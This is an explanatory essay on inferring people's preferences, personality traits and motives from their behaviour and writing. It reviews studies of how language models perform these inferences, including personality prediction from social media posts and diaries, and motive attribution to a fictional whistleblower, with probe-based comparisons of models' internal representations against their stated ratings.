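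The simplicity argument measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function yields the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the table's three middle rows add little more than a line or two to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. The sensible explanation in the first row needs extra information about which of Dana's acts are lapses and how serious they are. The explanation in the last row puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward from the first row, so it is about as complex as the first.

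Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the middle explanations are close to the shortest, and that reversing an explanation hardly changes its length, for any programming language that can express the necessary steps briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is substantially longer. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, and that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Reversing an explanation could still change its probability a lot, because under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times less probable than the other. But the theorem doesn't establish which of the two is longer.

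### Assumptions and other evidence

People constantly interpret one another despite this problem, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they couldn't have learned from observation alone, about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, most people would assume that nobody wants the opposite of everything they do. The café model also relies on such assumptions, since its 0.59 depends both on the walks and on the modellers' decision to treat impatience as a likely failing.

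Irrational behavior can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behavior does, if the observer knows how the person is irrational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing a path near a hole, with rewards of different sizes on offer. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her path.

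Knowing how somebody reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a full house and can lose only to four tens. Her opponent, Bob, is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead a rational player to call. If she were a computer program and we knew what its variables meant, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a person, we would normally watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that still requires assumptions about people.

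We could also ask her, but what people say they want may differ from what they choose. The same problem arises when we study the preferences of language models themselves. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others and for the environment in dedicated preference questions than in a strategic game, where their choices favoured their own payoff. The study estimates preferences and planning errors together, much as the café model does. But as with Dana's biscuits, we still can't tell whether the answers or the game showed what the models "really" prefer.

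A language model has more to go on than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only behaviour. Its training text is full of people confessing to lapses, making excuses and explaining each other, so the model has presumably absorbed many of the shared assumptions, though that doesn't mean it applies them well.

### Language models and changeable people

Nobody seems to have given Alice's walk to a current language model and compared its answer with people's. The nearest evidence concerns the likelihoods such an inference would need. Liu and colleagues found that models predicted people would choose gambles more rationally than they do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of small models, suggests that they also have difficulty with impatience. Their discount rates varied wildly from trial to trial, whereas people's choices were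 more than 90% consistent. Telling a model to answer as a heroin user made the 4-billion-parameter version more impulsive but made the 8-billion-parameter version less impulsive when it reasoned step by step, apparently because it drew on stories of recovery. A model that predicts an addict will behave like somebody in recovery would misinterpret a relapse. Larger models may well do better.

The evidence about people whose preferences change is much better. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users in *HorizonBench*. One user likes Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job but doesn't state the new preference in that conversation. Later she asks a question, and the model has to pick the reply that suits her best from five options. When a preference has changed,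 one of the wrong options usually fits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. They could do so because Li and colleagues kept only questions that all five models on a panel, some of them among the 25, got wrong without the history. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. Of their wrong answers, 29.2% matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The bias towards old preferences is therefore consistent but small, and most of the low scores must have another cause.

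In a follow-up with newer models, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut the history down to the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra then scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. Both models often failed to infer the new preference, but could use it when told about it.

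Some reluctance to infer that a preference has changed would be reasonable. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of planned life events were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 preference histories from real users' activity and classed 77% as reinforced, meaning that the user kept returning to the same kind of thing. But 59% of the questions in *HorizonBench* concern a changed preference, so a model that assumed a realistic rate of change would seem too reluctant to infer one.

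I doubt this explains the whole failure. A panel of three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, and at least two of them picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Many histories also contained later hints, and in most of those histories the new preference came up more often than the old one. Models didn't reliably do better when the new preference came up more often.

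Explicit changes of mind can cause the opposite error. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tested whether models could recall what somebody had believed before changing their mind, and accuracy dropped sharply, including in larger models. The latest statement apparently interferes with recall of the earlier one. Judging whether a person is a hypocrite or has sincerely changed their mind requires knowing both statements and their order. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, likewise found that ten models scored 44.7% below people on average at following mental states through connected scenes, and struggled especially with how those states shifted.

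People also behave differently in different settings without changing their minds. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help score 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales, with three posts from different forums for each of 1,667 users. They attribute about 74% of the variation to differences within the same person, but *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that this figure includes measurement noise. There may be a lot of noise, since the two scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same scale. Harry and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling error inflates their estimate of the differences between people. With three posts per person and no correction, pure noise would produce a between-person share of 25%, and their estimates range from 25% to 31% across the scales. I wouldn't use these numbers to judge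 how changeable people are.

### Changing an impression after contrary behaviour

Good and bad acts needn't count equally when an observer revises a judgement of someone's character. Suppose a dishonest colleague takes money from the coffee fund on 5% of days and an honest one on 0.1%. Seeing one theft multiplies the odds that a colleague is dishonest by 50. Seeing a day without a theft multiplies them by about 0.95 (0.95/0.999), so it takes 78 clean days to cancel one theft. An observer who lets one bad act outweigh months of good ones may therefore be reasoning correctly.

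People's impressions differ in how easily they change, so there isn't a single human pattern for a language model to match. *Keeping up impressions* reports that a little contrary evidence can undo a favourable impression of someone's agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability, while impressions of extraversion and openness are more resistant. Spontaneous trait judgements can be even harder to change. In *Easy to Make, Hard to Revise*, they stayed the same when new information contradicted them, and they lasted for at least 48 hours.

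The closest experiment with language models describes people with adjectives instead of acts. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people give more weight to what they hear first about a person. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapted his test for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to choose between job candidates in 200 pairs, where both candidates had the same three good and three bad qualities, listed in opposite orders. GPT-4o chose the candidate with the good qualities listed first in 65.5% of cases and the one with the bad qualities listed first in 31%. Gemini was evenly split, and Claude refused to choose every time, answering that the candidates were identical.

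When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, the preference went the other way:

| Model | Higher rating with good qualities first | Higher rating with bad qualities first | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

The order of the adjectives shouldn't matter, since the list is the same. GPT-4o's preference reversed with the format of the question, which suggests that it had no settled way of combining mixed evidence about a person. But a list of adjectives already contains the conclusions about a person, so the test is weak evidence of what a model would do if a colleague it had judged honest stole money.

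Models may also pay too little attention to what people do. Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, describes a test with nearly 26,000 invented events such as "a professor praises a student". Most models, including versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4, based their impressions mainly on who was acting, almost regardless of what they did or to whom. Such a model's impression of the professor would probably change little after an act of cruelty. However, the test compared the models' impressions with a sociological theory's predictions and presented each event separately.

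There is therefore little evidence on how models revise their judgements of people. Researchers have tested how a user's past conduct affects a model's response to later, possibly harmful requests. But nobody seems to have run the more basic experiment of showing a model several acts that suggest a trait, then some that contradict it, and asking for the probability of the trait after each act. The model would also estimate how likely each act is with and without the trait. If its judgement barely changed, researchers could then tell whether it had ignored the new evidence or considered it weak.

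## Inferring personality from what people write

Psychologists measure personality with standard questionnaires, so researchers can compare the personality a model infers for someone with that person's questionnaire score. They need only questionnaire answers and a writing sample from each person.

Most of these studies use the Big Five, a set of traits that each range from low to high. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* describes openness as curiosity, imagination and a willingness to try new things, conscientiousness as being organised and responsible, and extraversion as being outgoing and energetic. Agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency towards worry, low mood and irritation.

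### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Suppose Dana fills in such a questionnaire. She rates each statement, such as that she is the life of the party, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements are reversed. For example, agreeing that she keeps quiet around strangers counts against extraversion, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. If she answers 2 and 3 to two ordinary statements and 4 to a reversed one, her answers count as 2, 3 and 2, and her extraversion score is their mean, 2.33.

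The BFI-2, a widely used version of the Big Five Inventory, has 12 statements for each trait. The BFI-10 has two, which makes its scores noisier. Psychologists estimate this noise from how consistently people respond to a trait's statements, and report it as a reliability between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning less noise. In *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026), the BFI-2's reliability ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 among 374 people. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), the BFI-10's ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness among 518 people.

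This noise limits how closely any prediction can match the scores. If the errors are random, the highest possible correlation with a score is the square root of its reliability. Even perfect estimates of people's true openness would correlate at only about 0.65 with Zhu and colleagues' scores, compared with 0.93 with Yang and Li's.

### Two hundred Facebook updates

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) is an early large test. It used data from 1,000 adults who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire through a Facebook application between 2007 and 2012 and donated their status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20 and rated each batch zero-shot, from 1 to 5, on each of the five traits. Peters and Matz averaged the ratings and compared them with the questionnaire scores.

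The average correlation was 0.29. The lowest was 0.22, for GPT-3.5 on conscientiousness, and the highest was 0.33, for GPT-4 on openness. GPT-4 did slightly better on every trait, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Most correlations came close to their maximum well before the models had read all 200 updates.

In earlier research, programs trained specifically to infer personality from Facebook text reached an average correlation of about 0.37. Friends did about as well as GPT-4. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated at 0.30 with the users' own. That figure is imprecise, because the margin of error with 68 people is more than 0.2 either way and the friends' questionnaire had only ten items.

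A correlation of 0.29 means that the models' ratings share about 8% of their variance with the self-reports (0.29² = 0.084). Suppose a model reads Dana's updates and rates her extraversion one standard deviation above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best guess at her questionnaire score is only 0.29 standard deviations above average. The chance that she is above average at all is 62%, when it was 50% before the model read a word. Given two random people, the chance that the model correctly picks the more extraverted one is:

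P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.29 this gives 59%.

The same ratings would be more useful to an advertiser, who doesn't care about Dana in particular. The tenth of users whom the model rates most extraverted would average about half a standard deviation above the mean. By showing them an advert written for extraverts, the advertiser would reach a noticeably more extraverted audience, although about three in ten would still score below average.

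### Different errors for men and women

Peters and Matz also tested whether the models were equally accurate for everyone. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, where their ratings of men and women did not differ significantly, and they greatly exaggerated the gap in agreeableness.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave ratings that were further from men's own scores than from women's on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 also made larger errors for men on openness, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion.

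A simple shift in the ratings would explain this pattern. Both models rated people too low on agreeableness and conscientiousness on average, and they rated men lowest, so men's ratings were furthest from their own scores. GPT-4 rated people too high on extraversion, and women highest, so its errors on that trait were larger for women. Both models overestimated neuroticism, and their ratings did not reflect that men report less of it.

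However, the models ranked people about equally well within each sex. Neither model was significantly worse at ranking older users, though GPT-3.5 made larger errors for them on openness and conscientiousness and smaller ones on agreeableness. GPT-4 showed no such differences. "Older" means the older half of a sample with an average age of 24, so the study provides little evidence about elderly people.

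This kind of bias does the most harm when someone applies a fixed cut-off. An employer that rejected every applicant below a certain agreeableness rating would turn away too many men, even though the model ranked men against each other as accurately as it ranked women.

### Diaries and interviews

Newer models haven't clearly done better on Facebook posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o rated the personalities of 1,214 people from two years of their posts. Its ratings correlated at 0.22 with self-reported extraversion, 0.17 with conscientiousness and 0.12 with agreeableness. The study used a ten-item questionnaire and adjusted for age and sex, and both choices probably lowered the correlations.

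Spoken diaries have given better results. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in Nature Human Behaviour, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models short daily video diaries and samples of people saying whatever came to mind. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, more than 160 people took part, and the models predicted how each would answer personality questions.

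The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by other people usually do, or better. The average of all seven models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had a mental health diagnosis or had sought treatment.

The study did not directly compare the AI's ratings with ratings by participants' friends or family. The university's announcement suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but this claim is based on typical figures from other research. The study also did not test whether accuracy differs by age, gender or race.

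A follow-up, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how much a diary reveals. It covers the 108 people who had kept the video diaries. Each had recorded about 15 entries of roughly 120 words, describing the day's most significant event and how they had behaved and felt. Six models, including GPT-5, scored the entries for five kinds of psychological problem, and Ringwald and colleagues averaged the models' scores.

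These averages had a mean correlation of 0.42 with people's daily reports about themselves, ranging from 0.32 for the hardest problem to 0.61 for negative emotion. They tracked one person's day-to-day changes less well (0.28). In a sample of 108, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.56, so the advantage over Facebook posts could be small.

Interviews gave a much worse result. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read transcripts averaging 2,955 words, in which people described the previous day and then experiences such as a frightening event at work. The correlations between its zero-shot ratings and people's self-reports ranged from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness, and a chain of thought didn't help.

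Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a similar model, GPT-4.1 mini, by training it further on interviews labelled with the right scores. In the better of two runs, its correlations on interviews it hadn't seen rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but the correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero.

The two high figures may overstate what the model learned about personality. The interviews came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and each study asked its own questions. If average scores differed between these groups, the model could do well just by recognising which group each person belonged to. A correlation of 0.72 is also surprisingly high for a two-item score with a reliability of 0.69, which should limit any prediction's correlation with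 the score to about 0.83. Testing the model within each group would show how much of its success came from telling the groups apart.

### From one questionnaire to nine others

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used questionnaire answers instead of writing. They gave several models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. For each participant, the models then had to fill in nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience, as that person would.

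Liu, Lu and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlates among the real participants, then did the same for the models' invented answers. Their main result, an R² above 0.88, measures how closely the two sets of correlations match, not how accurately the models predict individual people. A model can do well on this measure by knowing that worriers tend to feel stressed, even if it is often wrong about which participants feel stressed. For the five reasoning models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores, averaged over the scales, was only 0.37 to 0.44.

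The models also exaggerated how closely traits go together. Correlations in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were about 1.42 times as strong as those in people's answers, so a correlation of 0.40 between two scales in people would be about 0.57 in Gemini's answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that the models filter out the noise in human answers. Correcting the human correlations for unreliability removed most of the exaggeration.

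That is plausible, but a simpler cause probably contributes too. The models predict all nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers, so they leave out everything else that affects how stressed or calm a person is. A plain linear regression has the same limitation, and it exaggerated the correlations by a factor of up to 1.55.

Language models are good at predicting which personality traits tend to go together. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and academic experts did. Applying these general patterns to a particular person is much harder.

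### Why the results differ

The last column of this table shows the chance of putting two randomly chosen people in the right order, calculated from each correlation with the formula above.

| Study | What the models read | Models | Correlation with self-reports | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 57–61% |
| *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity* | Two years of Facebook posts | GPT-4o | 0.12 to 0.22 (three traits) | 54–57% |
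| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 one-minute diaries | Six models, averaged | 0.32 to 0.61 (psychological problems) | 60–71% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview | GPT-5 mini | −0.09 to 0.16 | 47–55% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (better run) | −0.14 to 0.72 | 46–75% |
| Liu, Lu and colleagues | 20 questionnaire answers | Five reasoning models | 0.37 to 0.44 (average for each model) | 62–65% |

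The amount of text doesn't explain the differences. Fifteen diary entries total about 1,800 words, fewer than the average interview or 200 Facebook updates, but they gave better results than either did zero-shot.

What people talk about seems to matter more. The diary prompt asked participants how they had behaved and felt, and they rated their symptoms at the end of the same day, so some of the agreement comes from people reporting the same feelings twice. A firefighter's account of a frightening call-out may reflect the job more than the firefighter's personality.

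Small changes to a question can alter how much people reveal about themselves. Yang and Li showed participants a picture full of characters and asked which one they most resembled at work, in the family and among friends, then which they liked most and least. Of the answers to the question about friends, 91% directly described the speaker, compared with 3.5% of the answers about the favourite character. Extraversion was the easiest trait to infer from the answers and openness the hardest. The participants answered at a workplace training session, where few people would volunteer that they are anxious and disorganised.

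The two studies also scored personality differently. Wright and colleagues had seven models answer personality questions on each person's behalf, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked one small model for five numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their more structured interviews partly explain their weaker zero-shot results. But the two studies also used different text, prompts, models and questionnaires, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used a large set of open-ended answers. Zero-shot models also did worst there, and agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the models more.

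How accurate a model seems can depend on whose judgement it is compared with. For conscientiousness, Peters and Matz found that the models' ratings and those of the users' friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' ratings of themselves. The models and friends may have made the same mistake, or less conscientious people may overrate themselves.

Some of the disagreement between studies arises only because they report results in different units. In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had models sort more than 2,400 essays by whether the writer was high or low on each trait. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time, which they describe as close to chance. But if the model and the questionnaire both split people into equal halves, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and a correlation of 0.29, which another paper reports as a success, corresponds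 to only 59% accuracy.

### Do models only recognise how a trait sounds?

A model might rate people by how closely their writing matches a learned stereotype of how neurotic or conscientious people talk. It would then miss neuroticism in someone who lies awake worrying but writes cheerfully.

Bhandarkar and colleagues had each model mark the passages in an essay that were relevant to a trait, deleted those passages, and had the model judge the trait from what was left. GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed at 57%. They conclude that models may make little use of the relevant content.

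Their detailed figures suggest something different for GPT-4o. With the whole essay, it rated 71% of the conscientious writers and 51% of the unconscientious ones as high in conscientiousness. Without the marked passages, those figures fell to 15% and 7%. The drop was almost as large for writers who didn't consider themselves conscientious, as the stereotype objection predicts. GPT-4o responded to passages that sounded conscientious, and unconscientious people often write such passages too.

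A model could also achieve some accuracy through gender stereotypes, by guessing the writer's sex and assigning a typical woman's or man's personality. Peters and Matz tested this indirectly by rescaling the models' ratings separately for men and women, which removes any average difference between the sexes. The correlations with self-reports hardly changed, so the models must have detected differences among women and among men. Stereotyping may be a greater risk when a prompt states someone's demographic details. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, a small study of invented questionnaire respondents, suggests that such details can cue stereotypes and distort how traits relate to one another.

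A stereotype can also be partly true, and then it is a reasonable prior. Liu, Lu and colleagues compared the models with a program that only matched questions with similar wording. The program reproduced the pattern of correlations much less well than the models did (an R² of 0.52), so the models were using more than similarities in wording. They may still have been using general knowledge about types of people.

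The best evidence that models detect something real comes from measures other than questionnaires. In Ringwald and colleagues' study, trainee clinicians interviewed the participants before the diaries began, and the models' scores for all five kinds of problem were related to what the clinicians found. If the models had recognised only how people like to present themselves, their scores would have matched those findings less closely.

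Models seem to do worst with people who are unusual. When a model scored Yang and Li's participants directly, it got their order partly right but their scores so wrong that guessing the average for everyone would have produced smaller squared errors. It overestimated low scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and underestimated high scores for neuroticism. In *Beyond Scales and Essays*, machine-inferred scores from short essays and chatbot interviews agreed well with questionnaires but distinguished less well between traits.

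The way a text sounds is also easy to change. Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff collected 140 self-descriptions from 70 people and seven language models, and had ten people and six chatbots rate the writers' personalities. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated the human writers higher than the human raters did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. The human raters tended to score the language models higher than the human writers on every trait, especially emotional stability. An anxious applicant who has a chatbot rewrite a cover letter may therefore seem unusually calm to an employer.

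## Inferring why a whistleblower spoke up

A personality score describes how someone tends to behave, but doesn't explain why they did one particular thing. Suppose Dana tells the finance department that a colleague has been claiming false expenses. She may think it is her duty, or want to protect whoever is losing the money. She may also want the colleague's job, or revenge for an old argument. Her report alone gives little evidence about which motive she had, because any of them could have led to it, and she may have had several.

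### Dr Bauer's possible motives

Psychologists in Germany and the Netherlands turned this kind of case into an experiment. Participants imagine working as a physician at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for services that patients never received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version of the story, he tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

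Each participant reads one version and rates 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each motive:

- **Duty** (the "deontic" motive), such as wanting to do the right thing
- **Concern for others** ("prosocial"), such as wanting to help others
- **Self-interest** ("individualistic"), such as wanting to gain an advantage
- **Intent to harm** ("competitive"), such as wanting to humiliate others

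Participants also rate Dr Bauer's moral character on 16 traits, including honesty and loyalty. The psychologists ran the experiment with 125 people and then, with slightly different wording, with 742. These are the average ratings in the larger sample:

| What Dr Bauer does | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 2.33 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
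| Tells the compliance department | 5.09 | 3.42 | 2.56 | 2.13 | 4.07 |
| Tells the authorities | 4.86 | 3.16 | 2.67 | 2.29 | 3.87 |
| Tells a newspaper | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.68 | 3.74 | 2.83 |

People evidently infer a doctor's motive from where the doctor reports the fraud. The compliance department could stop it quietly, so a doctor who goes to a newspaper has picked the option that embarrasses Dr Schmitt most. Ratings of concern for others change much less, perhaps because "others" can include both the patients, whom reporting may help, and Dr Schmitt, whom silence may help.

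### Similar verdicts on character, different motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave the same scenario and statements to five models. Each model answered each version of the story as 200 simulated people, whose ages, genders and student status were drawn to resemble the smaller human sample. The models then repeated the task with simulated people drawn to resemble the larger sample.

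The models largely reproduced people's ranking of Dr Bauer's character, which was highest for telling the compliance department and lowest for staying silent. In the comparison with the smaller sample, human and model averages correlated at 0.90 or higher. However, each correlation is based on only four averages and can hide a large disagreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who stayed silent and the one who went to the press almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

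The models and people differed much more in how they rated motives. Averaged over the four versions, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher and duty 0.70 points higher than the people in the smaller sample did. They rated intent to harm 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 points lower. The next table shows how ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, again using the smaller human sample.

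| Change in rating of | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |

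People rated a person's concern for others the same whether or not that person reported wrongdoing, but every model gave higher ratings when the person reported it, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Adding a constant to the models' ratings or rescaling them couldn't remove this difference, because only the models treat reporting as evidence of kindness.

Among the three versions in which Dr Bauer reports the fraud, all five models, like people, rated intent to harm highest when he went to the newspaper, but their ratings for that version ranged from only 1.32 to 2.63, compared with 3.68 from people in the smaller sample. The models would show this pattern if they began with a lower prior probability that a whistleblower is spiteful. Suppose a spiteful whistleblower goes to the press 40% of the time and to the compliance department 20% of the time, while anyone else does so 10% and 60% of the time.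 An observer who thinks one whistleblower in ten is spiteful would put the probability of spite at 31% after a leak to the press and 4% after an internal report. An observer who thinks only one in fifty is spiteful would put it at 8% and 1%. Ratings from 1 to 6 aren't probabilities, and nobody measured the models' priors here, so this is only a possible explanation.

Wu and Dreher also compared how people's and models' ratings of motives related to their ratings of character. Among people, each extra point on the rating of intent to harm went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, holding the other motives constant. The link was weaker in four of the five models. This may partly be because the models rarely gave high ratings for intent to harm, which makes the link hard to estimate. Wu and Dreher hadn't preregistered this analysis, meaning that they hadn't publicly fixed it in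 advance.

### Represented and reported motives

A model that rates a whistleblower's motives charitably may represent little malice internally. Alternatively, it may represent more malice than it reports, because post-training discouraged accusations against people who report fraud.

In a follow-up, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these cases in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Their method had four steps:

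1. They wrote 70 short everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, Tom believes in following rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to cause the tenant trouble after an argument.
2. For each motive, they trained a linear probe to recognise the texts that state it. The probe uses the model's activations just before it answers a question about the text.
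3. They gave the model the Dr Bauer story and one statement to rate. At the point where it was about to answer, they recorded the probe's reading and the average rating implied by the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6.
4. They converted both measurements to a common scale, on which texts stating the motive average 1 and texts stating its opposite average 0. They treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest.

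The conversion is the same for the probe and the rating:

position = (measurement − average for opposite motive) / (average for stated motive − average for opposite motive)

If the model's duty ratings average 5.0 for texts that state duty as the motive and 2.5 for texts that state intent to harm, a duty rating of 4.5 for Dr Bauer converts to (4.5 − 2.5) / (5.0 − 2.5), or 0.8. If the probe's reading also converts to 0.8, the rating matches how strongly the model represents duty. If the probe's reading converts to only 0.3, the rating indicates more duty than the probe detects.

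As a check on the texts, three volunteers identified the motives, and 98% of their 560 judgements matched the intended one. Before running the main test on 200 new simulated respondents per version of the story, Wu and Shi preregistered how they would decide between the two explanations. The decision depended on the two versions in which Dr Bauer tells the compliance department or the authorities:

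| Motive | Compliance department: probe | Compliance department: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the 95% intervals for the difference between probe reading and rating included zero. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice in a whistleblower and doesn't suppress it. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were clearly higher than the probe readings, so they conclude that the model's answers attribute more virtue to the whistleblower than it represents internally.

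### How secure the two conclusions are

The low reading for malice is informative because the probe could detect malice in this story. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The claim that the model doesn't suppress malice is less certain. In the compliance department version, the rating was 0.12 below the probe's reading. Wu and Shi repeatedly resampled the 70 events to calculate an interval for this difference, which runs from −0.12 to 0.06. Because the estimate is at the edge of the interval, almost every resample must have produced a smaller gap than the full data, which suggests that the resampling itself shrinks the gap. Another standard method corrects for this by reflecting the interval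 around the estimate, and would give −0.30 to −0.12, which excludes zero.

The gaps of 0.12 and 0.15 correspond to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the original six-point scale. Across the four versions of the story, Gemma rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, so a little suppression could explain a noticeable part of the difference. But most of the malice missing from Gemma's ratings also seems to be missing from its representation, at least along the direction the probe measures.

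The probe for self-interest is less reliable. A sentence about Dr Bauer competing with Dr Schmitt for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The rating apparently reflected something the probe didn't detect. The same could happen with the other motives, in which case a rating above the probe's reading might mean only that the probe had missed something.

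This matters most for duty. When the story stated that Dr Bauer acted from professional duty, the probe's reading rose to between 0.84 and 0.92 and the rating to between 1.41 and 1.44. The rating still exceeded the reading by at least 0.49, about as much as in the original story. Because the text now states the motive, the model can't be inventing it at the last moment. A simpler explanation is that exposing medical fraud seems more like fulfilling a moral obligation than telling a landlord about a dog does. That difference could make ratings higher for the hospital story than for the everyday events even if the model added nothing to what it represented.

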